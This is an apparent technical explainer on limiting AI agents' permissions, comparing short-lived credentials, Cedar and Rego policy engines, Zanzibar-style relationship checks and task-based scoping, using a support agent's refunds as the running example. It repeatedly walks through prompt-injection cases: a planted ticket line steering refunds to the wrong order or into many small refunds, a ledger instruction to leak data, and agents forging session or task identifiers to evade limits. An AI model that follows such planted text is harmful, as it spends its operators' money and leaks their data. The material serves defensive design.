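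There is also a practical obstacle, because AWS applies session policies to its own services. A policy could confine the agent to one file or storage area, but a shop with its own payment service would have to check order numbers and amounts in that service or in a layer in front of it.

### Current advice for agents

In July 2026 Microsoft advised companies to give each agent one lasting identity and put time limits on its entitlements, meaning its activated roles, tokens or approvals. The agent keeps a minimal set of permissions, gains narrow extra ones for a workflow and loses them when the workflow ends. A stable identity gives the agent a named owner and lets administrators suspend it in one place. Badman and Kosinski also describe the alternative, creating an account for a single task and destroying it afterwards, and report growing use of this approach for service accounts.

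In addition to time limits, Microsoft recommends building roles around small units of work, such as creating a draft ticket, and restricting each role by resource, data and operation. It also warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

In guidance from April 2026, AWS assumes that an agent may use any permission it has. The role limits what all the agent's tools can do, and the software around the model requests a narrower session for each tool call. This works only for companies that control that software. A developer who installs a ready-made coding assistant can choose its role but cannot insert a session policy at each call, so the company has to narrow the role beforehand. An agent that can run shell commands may also reach AWS without going through the tools.

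AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes, with a policy fitted to each task. If the refund takes one minute, even the shortest session leaves the credential working for 14 minutes after the task ends. On AWS's maturity scale for agent security, short-lived credentials with session policies are at level 3, above the level where each agent only has its own role.

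In Silverlock's design, the credential expires no later than the task. An organization writes a template for each kind of task, such as "refund one order and record it in one ticket". When a task starts, the system grants only the access allowed by all three of the template, the authority of the person who started the task, and the authority of the agent service. It then applies the resource owner's rules. A trainee's 30-euro limit would therefore still apply. The agent cannot raise the resulting limits, and renewing the credential cannot extend the task's maximum lifetime. Templates also reduce administrative work, since 2,000 refunds a day need one template rather than 2,000 policies. Something still has to fill in the correct order number and amount for each refund, such as order 8812 and 40 euros.

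Permissions can also shrink during the task. In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers under a permission ceiling that lasts ten minutes. At the start, it can fetch the report, read the ledgers, contact the processor's support desk and post a fixed-format result to the finance team. When the report arrives, the system closes the routes to the processor and its support desk before showing the report to the model. The agent then reads an instruction planted in a ledger to send the account history to that desk. The attempt fails, even though the original ceiling allowed support requests and the ten minutes have not run out.

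Silverlock gives no test results for this worked example. He acknowledges that data could still escape through an approved destination that an attacker controls, or by a path the system does not monitor. He also considers it an unsolved problem when one agent serves several people with different permissions. The support agent would have this problem if it carried what it had read for one employee into a task for another.

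### How many companies work this way

CyberArk (2026), which sells privileged-access software, reported in January that only 1% of organizations had fully implemented a modern just-in-time model. In the same survey, 91% said at least half of their privileged access was always on.

The polling firm Censuswide surveyed 500 workers in the United States between November 11 and 21, 2025, including software engineers, database administrators, IT support specialists and people who design access systems. The 1% represents about five respondents. It counts only full implementation, so many companies could still use temporary elevation for some of their administrators. The 91% is better evidence of ordinary practice, but it relies on what respondents believed about their employers' systems, and some of them would not see every privileged account in their jobs. CyberArk's announcement does not include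 the wording of the questions, and the company benefits from a result that makes its market look underserved.

Of the respondents, 45% said their organizations applied the same privileged-access controls to AI agents as to people, and 33% said they lacked clear policies for AI access. Even so, 76% considered their strategy ready for AI, cloud and mixed environments. The survey covered privileged access, so it doesn't show how many companies limit an agent with an everyday role like Dana's. In the same survey, 66% said traditional access reviews delayed projects, and 63% said employees bypassed controls to work faster.

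## The second view: decide every request by written policy

While the support role is active, even for ten minutes, the agent can refund any order. Supporters of written policy would check each refund request as it arrives. If a decision point compares every request with rules about the principal, the action, the resource and the circumstances, an identity-based system can be as precise as its rules. The agent could keep one lasting identity, and the system could still refuse its request to refund order 9400, because the rules would cover the order, the amount and the task.

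Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access. Surapani and colleagues apply it to tool calls, where an agent's plan becomes an action outside the model. At each call, a system can check whose authority the agent is using and for which task, which it could not have checked when it issued a broad credential at the start of the day.

AWS, which sells a checkpoint of this kind, argues that it should sit outside both the agent and its tools. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a language model cannot affect the outside world directly, because a surrounding program makes the calls the model proposes. Planted text can override instructions in a prompt, but a separate checkpoint applies the same rules even when such text has misled the model. Checks written into each tool are more reliable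 than prompt instructions, but a company with 50 tools has to keep 50 sets of checks consistent. AWS also warns that people tire of approving every step.

### How Cedar reaches a decision

AWS developed Cedar, an open-source language for writing access rules separately from an application's code. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the need for this separation with a to-do list program that nests four access conditions inside one function. A programmer who omits a single "not" changes who has access, and an auditor has to read the program to discover the change.

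A Cedar policy has an effect, either "permit" or "forbid", and a scope, which can restrict the principals, actions and resources it covers. It can also have conditions that refer to attributes of the principal or resource, or to the context, a record of facts about the request such as the time. The application supplies the attributes and the context.

For any request, let P be the set of permit policies that the request satisfies and F the set of forbid policies that it satisfies. Cedar's rule is

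allow ⇔ P ≠ ∅ and F = ∅.

If no policy applies, Cedar refuses the request. One forbid policy overrides any number of permits, and the order of the policies makes no difference. Suppose the shop permits support staff to make refunds of up to 500 euros and forbids refunds on orders under review for fraud. An administrator who later adds another permit cannot accidentally allow refunds on those orders.

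Before using a policy, a company can check it against a schema, which lists the types of principal and resource, their attributes and the actions that apply to them. The check catches misspelled attributes and comparisons between incompatible types, and warns about conditions that can never be true.

Validation matters because of what happens when a policy produces an error. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, explain that Cedar ignores a policy if its evaluation fails. Ignoring a permit can only make the outcome stricter, but ignoring a forbid removes a prohibition. The shop's two rules might look like this, with amounts in cents because Cedar has no floating-point numbers:

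```
permit (
  principal in Role::"support",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
)
when { context.amountCents <= 50000 };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
)
when { resource.underReview };
```

Suppose order 9400 came from an older database and has no "underReview" attribute.

| Value of "underReview" | Forbid policy | Decision on a €480 refund |
|---|---|---|
| true | satisfied | refused |
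| false | not satisfied | allowed |
| missing | error, so Cedar ignores it | allowed |

If the schema marks the attribute as optional, the validator rejects this forbid policy until its author tests whether the attribute exists. The obvious fix, `resource has underReview && resource.underReview`, passes validation, but a missing attribute makes the condition false, so Cedar still allows the refund. To block the refund when the attribute is missing, the author has to forbid refunds unless the attribute is present and false. The validator's guarantee also depends on the application supplying data that matches the schema.

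### Proving that two policies agree

Testing a revised policy on a few hundred sample requests can miss the one that matters. Cedar's symbolic compiler instead translates policies into logical formulas for a solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. To compare policy sets A and B, the compiler asks the solver whether

∃ q, d: allow_A(q, d) ≠ allow_B(q, d),

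where q is a request and d the data about the principals and resources. If the solver finds such a pair, the developer gets a concrete request on which the two sets differ. If no such pair exists, A and B give the same answer to every request that fits the schema.

In an example from AWS, a policy grants bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 units unless they contain a limited-edition product. A developer then edits the exception to apply only when the order also exceeds 200 units. An order for 73 limited-edition units now gets the discount, even though adding a condition looks like it tightens the policy. The solver compares the two versions and marks the discount action as more permissive.

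Cedar's designers limited the language to make such answers possible. For example, Cedar lets groups contain other groups but never in a circle. A formula stating this for every possible group could prevent the solver from reaching an answer. Cutler and colleagues noticed that any one policy refers to a finite number of entities, so the compiler states the rule only for those entities. In their tests on three sample applications, translating and solving a comparison took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

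The solver compares rules only with other rules, so it can't check them against what their author meant. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a refund limit of "$500 or less", but its code requires an amount below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The code is consistent, so a solver would expose the mistake only if someone also wrote the correct version for comparison. The same problem arises with policies that a language model drafts from plain English.

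### What the proofs cover

Cedar exists in two versions. One is a short model in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs about them. The other is the production engine, written in Rust by AWS and about nine times as long. Disselkoen and colleagues proved in Lean that the model refuses requests by default, gives forbid policies priority and always finishes. They also proved that a policy the validator accepts cannot cause a type error.

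Those proofs cover the Lean model, not the Rust engine that companies run. To check that the two agree, the team generates millions of random policies, requests and data sets, runs both versions and compares the answers. The team found four bugs in the validator while working on the proofs, and 21 more across Cedar through random testing. Six of those 21 appeared in tests of the parser, which turns a policy's text into a form the engine can evaluate and has no Lean model. This is unusually careful engineering, but random tests can only make a mismatch between the model and the engine unlikely, not rule it out.

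Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026), in *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, make this criticism and add that the flaw is often in the code that handles a request before it reaches the decision engine. They list flaws in commercial security gateways where the policy was correct but the surrounding code misread the request. In one Palo Alto Networks product, two components interpreted the same web address differently, which let attackers bypass the login. They generate enforcement code from a specification and prove that it makes the specified decision. The tradeoff is a much smaller language without wildcard matching, and their demonstration has room for eight rules.

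In 2024, Cutler and colleagues had completed the proofs behind the solver translation on paper and were still working on the Lean version. According to *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), AWS announced a Lean-verified compiler in June 2025.

### Open Policy Agent

Open Policy Agent is an older and more general engine. The "agent" in its name is a policy component, not a language model. An enforcement point sends it a document called "input" in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The engine then evaluates rules, written in a language called Rego, against this input and stored JSON called "data", such as the list of employees and their roles.

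Rego has no built-in concept of permission. Policy writers choose what to call the result, whether a prohibition overrides a permission and what happens when no rule applies. They can also search lists or follow chains of relationships. Cutler and colleagues concede that this makes Rego more expressive than Cedar but point out that its running time can be hard to predict. Most of them worked at AWS, so their judgement of which language is easier to read deserves some caution. Their point about analysis is firmer, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs in Datalog, the family of languages to which Rego belongs, are equivalent. Rego therefore cannot offer Cedar's guarantee for every policy.

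Rego has a similar problem with missing attributes. If a rule named "deny" refers to a field that the input lacks, the rule produces no result. A policy that allows every request without a "deny" result will then let the request through.

Companies usually distribute rules and data in bundles, which are archives that each copy of the engine downloads from a central server. A local copy answers quickly and can keep working if the server fails, but its rules and data may be out of date. If each copy checks for a new bundle every 60 seconds, a withdrawn permission can stay in effect for about a minute.

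The engine can run as a sidecar (a separate process beside one service) or behind a gateway that handles requests to many services. A sidecar at the shop's payment service could check every refund, whoever requested it. A gateway in front of the agent's tools covers more services with one set of rules, but it checks only the requests that pass through it.

### The refund rule in both languages

To judge Dana's refund, the decision point needs to know what she asked for. Suppose the grant service has created a record for her task, with an identifier, order 8812, a limit of 4,000 cents and an expiry of 10:10. The enforcement point places this record in the context under the name "grant", along with the task identifier attached to the request, the requested amount and the current time. The Cedar rule is

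```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support-agent",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  context.taskId == context.grant.taskId &&
  resource == context.grant.order &&
  context.amountCents <= context.grant.limitCents &&
  context.now < context.grant.expires
};
```

and the same rule in Rego is

```
package shop.refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
  input.principal == "support-agent"
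  input.action == "refund"
  input.context.taskId == input.context.grant.taskId
  input.resource == input.context.grant.order
  input.context.amountCents <= input.context.grant.limitCents
  input.context.now < input.context.grant.expires
}
```

In Rego, every line inside the braces must be true for the rule to allow a request, and the default line refuses everything else, which Cedar does automatically. Both rules allow a 40-euro refund on order 8812 at 10:02. They refuse a 480-euro refund on order 9400 at 10:03 and a 50-euro refund on order 8812. A single rule covers every refund, like one of Silverlock's templates, because only the grant record changes.

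The new rule limits the agent only if no other permit covers the request. If the agent still belongs to the support role, the earlier 500-euro permit allows the refund on order 9400. The shop could remove the agent from the role, or keep the role and turn the new rule into a forbid that applies unless the four conditions hold. However, if the enforcement point leaves out the grant record, the forbid produces an error, Cedar ignores it, and the role's 500-euro limit applies again. If the shop instead removes the agent from the role and keeps the new rule as a permit, the same fault leads to a refusal.

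### How fast the engines are

If the payment service has to wait for a decision on every request, developers might skip the check or reuse old answers when the engine is slow. Cutler and colleagues compared Cedar with Rego and OpenFGA, an open-source engine for relationship checks. They wrote the rules of three applications in all three languages and confirmed that the engines gave the same answers. For each data size, they generated 200 random data sets and tested each with 500 requests.

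| Application | Cedar's speed relative to OpenFGA | Cedar's speed relative to Rego |
|---|---|---|
| Document sharing | 28.7 times | 60.4 times |
| Code hosting | 34.4 times | 80.8 times |
| To-do lists | 35.2 times | 42.8 times |

These ratios average the median times across data sizes. In the document-sharing application, Cedar's median rose from 4 to 5 microseconds as the numbers of users, groups, documents and folders each grew from 5 to 50. Rego's rose from 76 to 676 microseconds and OpenFGA's from 89 to 219.

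The test favours Cedar in some respects. All three applications depend on nested groups, which Cedar handles directly and Rego has to work out within the policy. The paper acknowledges that calculating group membership in advance would have greatly improved Rego's scaling. OpenFGA's developers told the researchers that its in-memory storage was mainly for debugging. The timings are for 2024 versions of the software and exclude network traffic and fetching data from storage.

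The differences hardly matter for an agent, because even Rego's 676 microseconds is far shorter than the time a language model usually takes to compose its next call. Speed would matter more if the shop wrote a separate policy for every task. Cedar can handle large collections of policies because it first selects those whose scope matches the principal and resource. In Cutler and colleagues' tests with many individual grants, this selection made decisions 10 to 18 times faster on average.

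### Policy gateways for tool calls

AWS made the main commercial service of this kind generally available in March 2026, after a preview in December 2025. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway intercepts calls between agents and their tools and evaluates each one before allowing it. Customers can change the rules without changing the agent's code. Open Policy Agent can be used in the same way, and researchers have used it to test how well a written policy limits what misled agents can do.

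The service builds its Cedar schema from the tools that the gateway offers through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Each tool becomes an action. When the agent requests the list of tools, the gateway leaves out those that the current rules would always forbid. The support agent would therefore not see a stock-adjustment tool that it may not use, but it would see the refund tool, because some refunds are allowed.

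AWS's *Schema constraints* shows how the service differs from Cedar in general. The resource in a policy must be the gateway, and companies cannot define their own resource types. An order number can appear only as one of the tool's input parameters. The rules can also use details from the caller's login token and the current time, but they cannot look up order 8812 in the shop's database to see who placed it. The Cedar rule above would need rewriting to take the terms of Dana's task from the token.

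Alternatively, the grant service could write one policy per task, with the order number and amount fixed in its text. AWS's *Limitations* lists a maximum of 1,000 policies per policy engine, so a day's 2,000 refunds would exceed the limit unless the service deleted old policies. If it deleted each policy promptly after ten minutes, only about 42 would exist at once.

The gateway also checks only the requests that pass through it. In the PocketOS case, the agent sent its request straight to the hosting provider, so a policy gateway could have refused the deletion only if the company's network had blocked every other route to the provider. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a second tool, for agents that run scripts. The tool's scripting language can access the computer only through operations that the runtime provides, and the runtime checks each operation against a Cedar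 policy.

### Who vouches for the context

A decision point can apply its rules correctly and still allow the wrong refund if it receives false information. The refund rule relies on information from several sources.

| Fact | Supplier | Can a misled agent change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the caller | identity service, in a signed token | no |
| Order and amount requested | the model, as tool parameters | yes |
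| Current time | gateway | no |
| Order, limit and expiry of the task | grant service | no, unless the agent fills in the record |

AWS draws the same distinction. In its discount example, the customer's tier comes from the login token, which the model cannot alter, while the model supplies the quantity and the products. Rules can safely limit values the model supplies, because the decision point compares a request for 480 euros directly with the limit, but they cannot safely treat those values as evidence about the world.

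One of AWS's own example rules has this flaw. It forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but it takes that date from the tool's input. A misled agent could enter yesterday's date for an order from last year and pass the check, although AWS says the gateway will always refuse late refunds. The rule works only if the refund tool looks up the real date or the agent's software fills it in without involving the model.

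This weakness predates AI agents. Another flaw on Iammongkol and colleagues' list, also in a Palo Alto Networks product, gave outsiders administrative access because the software accepted a web request header, which any sender could set, as proof of login.

The task record is the hardest case of the problem, because proving the agent's identity doesn't prove what Dana asked for. If the agent itself prepares the record after reading ticket 311, the customer's line in the ticket may lead the agent to write 9400. The rule then compares 9400 with 9400 and allows the refund.

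### Why many small refunds pass

With the correct record in place, the customer could still request 480 euros by using the line in ticket 311 to instruct the agent to refund 40 euros on order 8812 twelve times. Cedar is stateless, meaning it evaluates each request without reference to earlier ones. Every refund therefore satisfies the rule until the task expires, and the total grows with the number of requests. A payment service that tracked refunds against the price paid would limit the total refunded on this order, but not across many orders.

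Surapani and colleagues name limits on such totals as one of the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization. The shop could supply the total refunded so far as part of the context and write

context.refundedCents + context.amountCents <= context.grant.limitCents.

Cedar would remain stateless, and the payment service would keep the count. The count has to include refunds still in progress, because otherwise two requests that arrive together could both pass against a total of zero. The service therefore has to reserve the 40 euros in the same step as the check. This is close to the usage counts that Thomas and Sandhu proposed in 1997.

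In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier tool calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes the same timing problem in Dogwood. If three transfers of 2,000 dollars arrive at once under a limit of 5,000, a rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, since none has finished. Changing one word makes the rule add up requests instead, and it then refuses the third. Cedar's solver analysis doesn't cover these history-based conditions, so a company that uses them to limit totals can't rely on it to prove that an edit hasn't widened access.

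AgentCore checks a history-based rule only against events from the same session. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the caller supplies the session's identifier, and a new session starts a new count. If the agent could choose that identifier, it could start a new session before each refund and stay under the limit, so the shop's own software should set the identifier for each task. Even then, a limit within one task would not restrict the total across the day's 2,000 tasks.

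History-based rules can also require one step before another. In one of AWS's examples, an agent may transfer money only to an account whose balance it looked up within the past hour. This would catch an account number the model invented, but a misled agent could look up the attacker's account before making the transfer. A rule that requires evidence of Dana's approval would be stronger, if the agent cannot record the approval itself.

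*Tether* (2026) describes a related difficulty in tracing data. An agent reads a list of servers, processes it with shell commands and uploads the result. The upload request alone contains nothing that links it to the original file. Dogwood can search a log of past calls, but it does not label files by origin, so the policy's author has to specify each step the data could pass through. With a general shell tool, a policy cannot cover even two steps, because Dogwood cannot extract the intermediate file's name from the command text.

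## Deciding by stored relationships between people, tasks and records

The Cedar rule for Dana's refund works only if something sends a record of her task with every request. Relationship-based access control stores such facts in a database as links, where the decision point can look them up. The decision point checks whether a chain of links connects the requested record to the caller. When a task ends, the grant service deletes a link without changing the rules.

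The best-known system of this kind is Google's Zanzibar (Pang, Caceres et al., 2019), which decides who can open a file in Drive or watch a private video on YouTube. OpenFGA and SpiceDB are open-source engines that follow its design and run on ordinary databases.

### How Zanzibar follows links

Zanzibar stores each link as a relation tuple, written

object#relation@user.

The tuple `group:support#member@dana` records that Dana belongs to the support group. The part after the @ can also be a userset, which means everyone who has a certain relation to a certain object. For example, `ticket:311#editor@group:support#member` makes every member of the support group an editor of ticket 311. A new colleague then needs only one tuple, which adds them to the group.

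Someone who can edit a ticket should also be able to read it. To avoid storing a redundant second tuple for every ticket, developers define rewrite rules that apply to all objects of a type. One rule might define a ticket's viewers as its editors plus everyone with a stored viewer link. Another might give a document the same viewers as its folder. Rules can combine sets of users by union, intersection or exclusion.

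To check a request, Zanzibar walks through the graph that these links form. Without rewrite rules, Pang and colleagues define the check for user U, object o and relation r as

CHECK(U, o#r) = (∃ tuple o#r@U) ∨ (∃ tuple o#r@S with CHECK(U, S)),

where S is a userset. The user needs either a direct link or membership in a set that has one. If Dana asks to view ticket 311, the walk goes as follows:

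1. Zanzibar looks for a stored viewer link from ticket 311 to Dana and finds none.
2. The rewrite rule counts editors as viewers, so it looks for editors of ticket 311.
3. It finds the userset `group:support#member`.
4. It looks up the group, finds Dana among the members and allows the request.

Zanzibar follows separate branches at the same time and stops once one of them determines the answer. Deeply nested groups would slow this search, so Zanzibar keeps a special index of them with the nesting already worked out.

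In 2019, Google reported more than 2 trillion stored tuples and a peak of about 4.2 million checks per second. Over three years, 95% of responses took less than 10 milliseconds and availability stayed above 99.999%. In measuring availability, Google counted an answer as successful if it arrived within 5 seconds, or within 15 if it needed very recent data. These are Google's own measurements of a system with more than 10,000 servers, so they are little help in predicting how fast OpenFGA would be on a shop's database.

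### The refund task as an object

Auth0's *Intent, Not Just Permissions* proposes storing the task itself as an object, with links to the user who started it, the agent doing it and the tools it needs. Auth0 sells a hosted service for relationship checks. In the shop, the task can link directly to records. A model in OpenFGA's language might be

```
model
  schema 1.1

type user
type agent

type task
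  relations
    define initiator: [user]
    define assignee: [agent]

type order
  relations
    define refund_task: [task]
    define can_refund: assignee from refund_task
    define can_read: can_refund

type ticket
  relations
    define note_task: [task]
    define can_add_note: assignee from note_task
    define can_read: can_add_note
```

The square brackets show which types of object a link can point to. The phrase "assignee from refund_task" tells the engine to find the tasks attached to an order and then the agents assigned to those tasks. When Dana gives her instruction, the grant service creates task t1 and writes four tuples:

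```
task:t1#initiator@user:dana
task:t1#assignee@agent:support
order:8812#refund_task@task:t1
ticket:311#note_task@task:t1
```

When the agent asks to refund order 8812, the engine looks up the tasks attached to that order, finds t1, confirms that t1 is assigned to the support agent, and allows the refund. If the customer's line in ticket 311 leads the agent to try to refund order 9400, the engine finds no task attached to that order and denies the request.

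After the agent records the refund, the grant service deletes `task:t1#assignee@agent:support`. The agent can no longer read or refund the order, or read or add to the ticket, because all four permissions depended on that tuple. The other three tuples now give nobody access, but the service should still delete them, because assigning t1 to another agent by mistake would give that agent the same permissions.

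The link to Dana has no effect on these answers. Auth0 acknowledges the same gap in its own model, where the application must separately check that the right user started the task. OpenFGA's *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents* recommends checking both the user's permissions and the task's. If Dana left the support team halfway through, the check on her permissions would stop the refund even though t1 still existed.

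### An agent with several open tasks

Suppose the agent is also working on task t2, in which another employee really has asked for a refund on order 9400. The customer's line in ticket 311 then succeeds, because the engine finds that t2 is attached to order 9400 and assigned to the support agent. It allows the refund even though the request came from the agent's work on t1.

Auth0's example code gives a scheduling agent access to a calendar for one task, then shows the engine denying a Slack message. But the check specifies only the agent and the tool, so it would allow the message if the agent had another open task that included Slack.

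OpenFGA's guidance avoids the problem by making the task the subject of the check. The question becomes whether t1 may refund order 9400, and the engine also verifies that the calling agent has been assigned t1. The enforcement point identifies the agent in a contextual tuple, which is a link that it sends with the check and the engine doesn't store. With t1 and t2 both open, the two methods give different answers:

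| Question sent to the engine | Answer |
|---|---|
| May the support agent refund order 9400? | yes, because of t2 |
| May task t1, run by the support agent, refund order 9400? | no |
| May task t1, run by another agent, refund order 8812? | no |

As with AgentCore's session identifiers, the software around the model has to attach the task identifier, or a misled agent could simply write t2.

### When a removed link still counts

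To answer quickly, relationship engines often use data that is a few seconds old. Pang and colleagues call the resulting danger the "new enemy" problem, because a person who has lost access to a document may still see material added afterwards. Here is how it could happen in the shop:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:04:00 | The grant service removes the agent from task t1. |
| 10:04:02 | Dana adds the customer's bank details to ticket 311. |
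| 10:04:03 | The agent asks to read the ticket. The nearest copy of the links dates from 10:03:58. |

The old copy still shows the agent assigned to t1, so the engine would let it read the bank details.

Zanzibar prevents this with a consistency token, which Google calls a zookie. When Dana saves the new text, the ticket system checks with Zanzibar that she may change the ticket. Zanzibar uses the latest data for this check and returns a zookie that encodes the time, 10:04:02. The ticket system stores the zookie with the text and includes it in the permission check when the agent tries to read the ticket. Zanzibar must then use data at least as recent as the zookie. This rules out the copy from 10:03:58, and any copy that is recent enough includes the agent's removal.

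Zanzibar can usually answer from the nearest copy of the links, because most content is much older than that copy. But the token protects new content, and a refund may involve none. If order 8812 has not changed since yesterday, its token allows a check against the data from 10:03:58, so the agent could make a refund three seconds after losing permission. Stale permission to read unchanged text does little harm, since the agent could have read it earlier, but each refund sends more money. Google's applications check changes to content against the latest data, and a payment service should do the same for refunds.

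Engines differ in how long they may keep using a deleted link. SpiceDB's default delay is about five seconds, according to *Read-After-Write Consistency* from AuthZed, the company behind SpiceDB. A caller can avoid this delay by sending SpiceDB's version of a zookie or by asking for the latest data. Auth0's *Query Consistency Modes* describes two layers of caching, each lasting 10 seconds, so the service may use a deleted link for up to 20 seconds.

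A 20-second delay hardly matters for a permission that lasts a year, but it would lengthen the exposure window of a one-minute task by a third. The delay can also hold up the start of a task, because the engine may refuse the agent's first request before the new links take effect. The grant service can prevent that by keeping the token it receives when it writes the links and having the enforcement point send that token with each check.

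OpenFGA has no such token yet, though its *Query Consistency Modes*, updated in September 2026, says the project is considering one. OpenFGA's cache is off by default, so every check uses current data. A company that turns it on can tell individual checks to skip it. OpenFGA suggests doing so for records that changed recently, but its sample code reverses the two cases, using the cache just after a change and going to the database when the change is old.

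AuthZed advises using fully up-to-date checks sparingly because they slow the system down. Zanzibar also depends on such checks being rare. In Google's traffic, checks that could use data more than ten seconds old were about a hundred times as common as those needing newer data. Dana's desk could reasonably make every check fully up to date, because with 2,000 refunds in a 480-minute day and two checks for each, the engine would receive only about one check every seven seconds.

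### Time and amount limits

The links attach Dana's task to order 8812 without mentioning 40 euros or an end time. OpenFGA can attach a condition to a link, so that the link counts only if an expression is true. For the refund, it might be

```
condition refund_terms(
  amount_cents: int, limit_cents: int,
  current_time: timestamp, expires: timestamp
) {
  amount_cents <= limit_cents && current_time < expires
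}
```

The model would then define `refund_task` as `[task with refund_terms]`. The grant service stores a limit of 4,000 cents and an expiry of 10:10 with the link. At each check, the enforcement point supplies the amount and the current time. If it also sends a limit, OpenFGA uses the stored limit instead.

| Refund on order 8812 | Time sent with the check | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| €40 at 10:02 | 10:02 | allowed |
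| €480 at 10:03 | 10:03 | refused |
| €40 at 10:12 | 10:12 | refused |
| €40 at 10:12 | 10:05, from a slow clock | allowed |

SpiceDB has a similar feature, described in AuthZed's *Caveats*. If the enforcement point omits the amount, SpiceDB returns a third answer besides yes and no, which says that the permission is conditional and lists the missing value. The enforcement point has to treat this as a refusal, because code that blocks a request only when the answer is "no" would let the refund through.

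SpiceDB can now enforce time limits using its database's clock instead of the caller's. The grant service writes a link with an expiry time, and SpiceDB ignores the link once that time arrives. Zelinskie (2025), in *The Evolution of Expiration*, explains that Google had published nothing on how Zanzibar handles expiry, so SpiceDB's users first had to schedule deletions or write caveats. Many wanted caveats only for expiry, but caveats left expired links in the database, which slowed checks. According to AuthZed's *Writing Relationships that Expire*, SpiceDB now deletes expired links automatically, by default after 24 hours. The links stop giving access as soon as they expire, although clocks may differ slightly between machines in a distributed database.

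Limits on the number of uses are weaker. OpenFGA's guidance for agents includes a condition that compares the number of calls so far with a maximum, but the engine doesn't count the calls. The application has to supply that number, so the payment service still has to keep count, as with Cedar.

### What links express well and badly

Stored relationships make it easy to look up who has access to what. Zanzibar can return all the people and groups with access to an object, which Google uses to build search indexes that respect permissions. OpenFGA's *AI Agent Authorization* describes queries in both directions, so an auditor could ask who can refund order 8812 or which orders the support agent can refund right now. The Cedar refund rule can't be searched this way because the order number arrives with each request. A list can be slightly out of date, which AuthZed considers safe for people browsing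 documents, since at worst they see a title they shouldn't. An agent that takes its next action from the list needs a fresh permission check before it acts.

Links also suit cases where one agent hands work to another. If the support agent starts a second agent to write the ticket entry, OpenFGA suggests either sharing the task or creating a narrower one. The shop could create task t3 with a link to ticket 311 and none to the order. But the engine in the model above does not check whether t3 is broader than t1, so the component that writes the links has to compare them.

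*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) lists delegation from one agent to another among the things that Zanzibar and its descendants do not handle natively. These engines can still follow a long chain of delegation once a developer has written the rules for it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) builds rules for delegation and scope on top of OpenFGA.

When several authorization paths lead to the same permission, removing one doesn't revoke the permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system in which a shared agent remains accessible as long as at least one independent authorization path is valid. That makes sense when two people use the same agent, but in the shop example the support role would provide a second path around the task limit, as the 500-euro permit did in Cedar.

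In OpenFGA's *Modeling Agents as Principals*, lasting access sets a general limit on what an agent may do, and task grants narrow that limit. This works only if the model requires both the role and the task.

The order of actions is harder to express as relationships. Surapani and colleagues point out that relationship-based control cannot determine whether a sequence of steps stays within an approved purpose. To make the refund come before the ticket entry, the grant service could wait for the payment service's confirmation before linking t1 to ticket 311. The engine would then enforce the order, but it would depend on the grant service to add the link at the right time. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* adds that an agent may be allowed to read each of two sources even though nobody has approved combining them.

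Old links can also accumulate, as old roles do. In Auth0's design, the application deletes a task's links when the task completes, and Auth0 warns that the grant stays in place if the deletion fails. If one in a hundred deletions failed at Dana's desk, 20 finished tasks would keep their permissions each day, or 7,300 a year. Giving every task link an expiry time would end these grants even if the cleanup never ran.

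### How close a task object comes to a capability

A task object has some useful features of a capability. It covers particular records, an agent can delegate part of the work under a narrower task, and the grant service can end one grant without affecting others. Including the task identifier in each request also specifies which grant the agent is using, which Hardy's compiler could not do when it wrote to a file.

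But the identifier t1 does not grant access by itself. The payment service still has to verify who is calling and check whether that caller has been assigned the task. The identifiers in Auth0's example are random and hard to guess, but they are not secret, because they also appear in the database and probably in logs. Someone who stole the agent's login could use any open task whose identifier they found there.

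## The third view: let the stated task fix what is allowed

The Cedar rule and the task links both depend on a record that Dana asked for a 40-euro refund on order 8812. Dana could create that record by filling in a form for every refund, but her instruction to the agent already contains the order number and the amount. In the third view, software reads that instruction and works out the permissions from it before the agent starts.

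Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that the reason companies settled for roles doesn't apply to AI agents. An access system has no information about what an employee is about to do, but an agent receives its task as text, and a program can read that text and choose the permissions almost at once. Noyan concludes that in this one respect an agent is easier to govern than a human employee.

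### Predicting which tools a task needs

Noyan's system has three layers, and an agent gets a permission only if all three allow it. The first is a role ceiling, which looks up the maximum set of permissions the employee's department may ever hold. The second is a task classifier, a small language model that reads the task description and estimates how likely the task is to need each permission. The system requires a higher likelihood to grant a dangerous permission than a harmless one. The third layer removes forbidden combinations of permissions. For example, outside the data department, an agent that can read the company database may not also make web requests, because with both permissions it could copy private data to an outside server.

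If R is the set of permissions in the role, T the set the classifier predicts and F the filter for forbidden combinations, the agent receives

G = F(R ∩ T).

This resembles the AWS session described earlier, with the classifier writing the session policy. The classifier runs separately from the agent, so the agent never states what access it needs and cannot argue for more.

To test the system, Noyan needed tasks with known permission requirements. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) uses 600 requests that a language model wrote as employees of TechCorp, a fictional software company with six departments. In a separate step, a model labelled each request with the fewest permissions it required. The 15 possible permissions included reading the database, writing to Slack and emailing outsiders. The labels closely matched an expert review of 60 requests. Noyan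 trained the classifier on 500 requests and tested it on the other 100.

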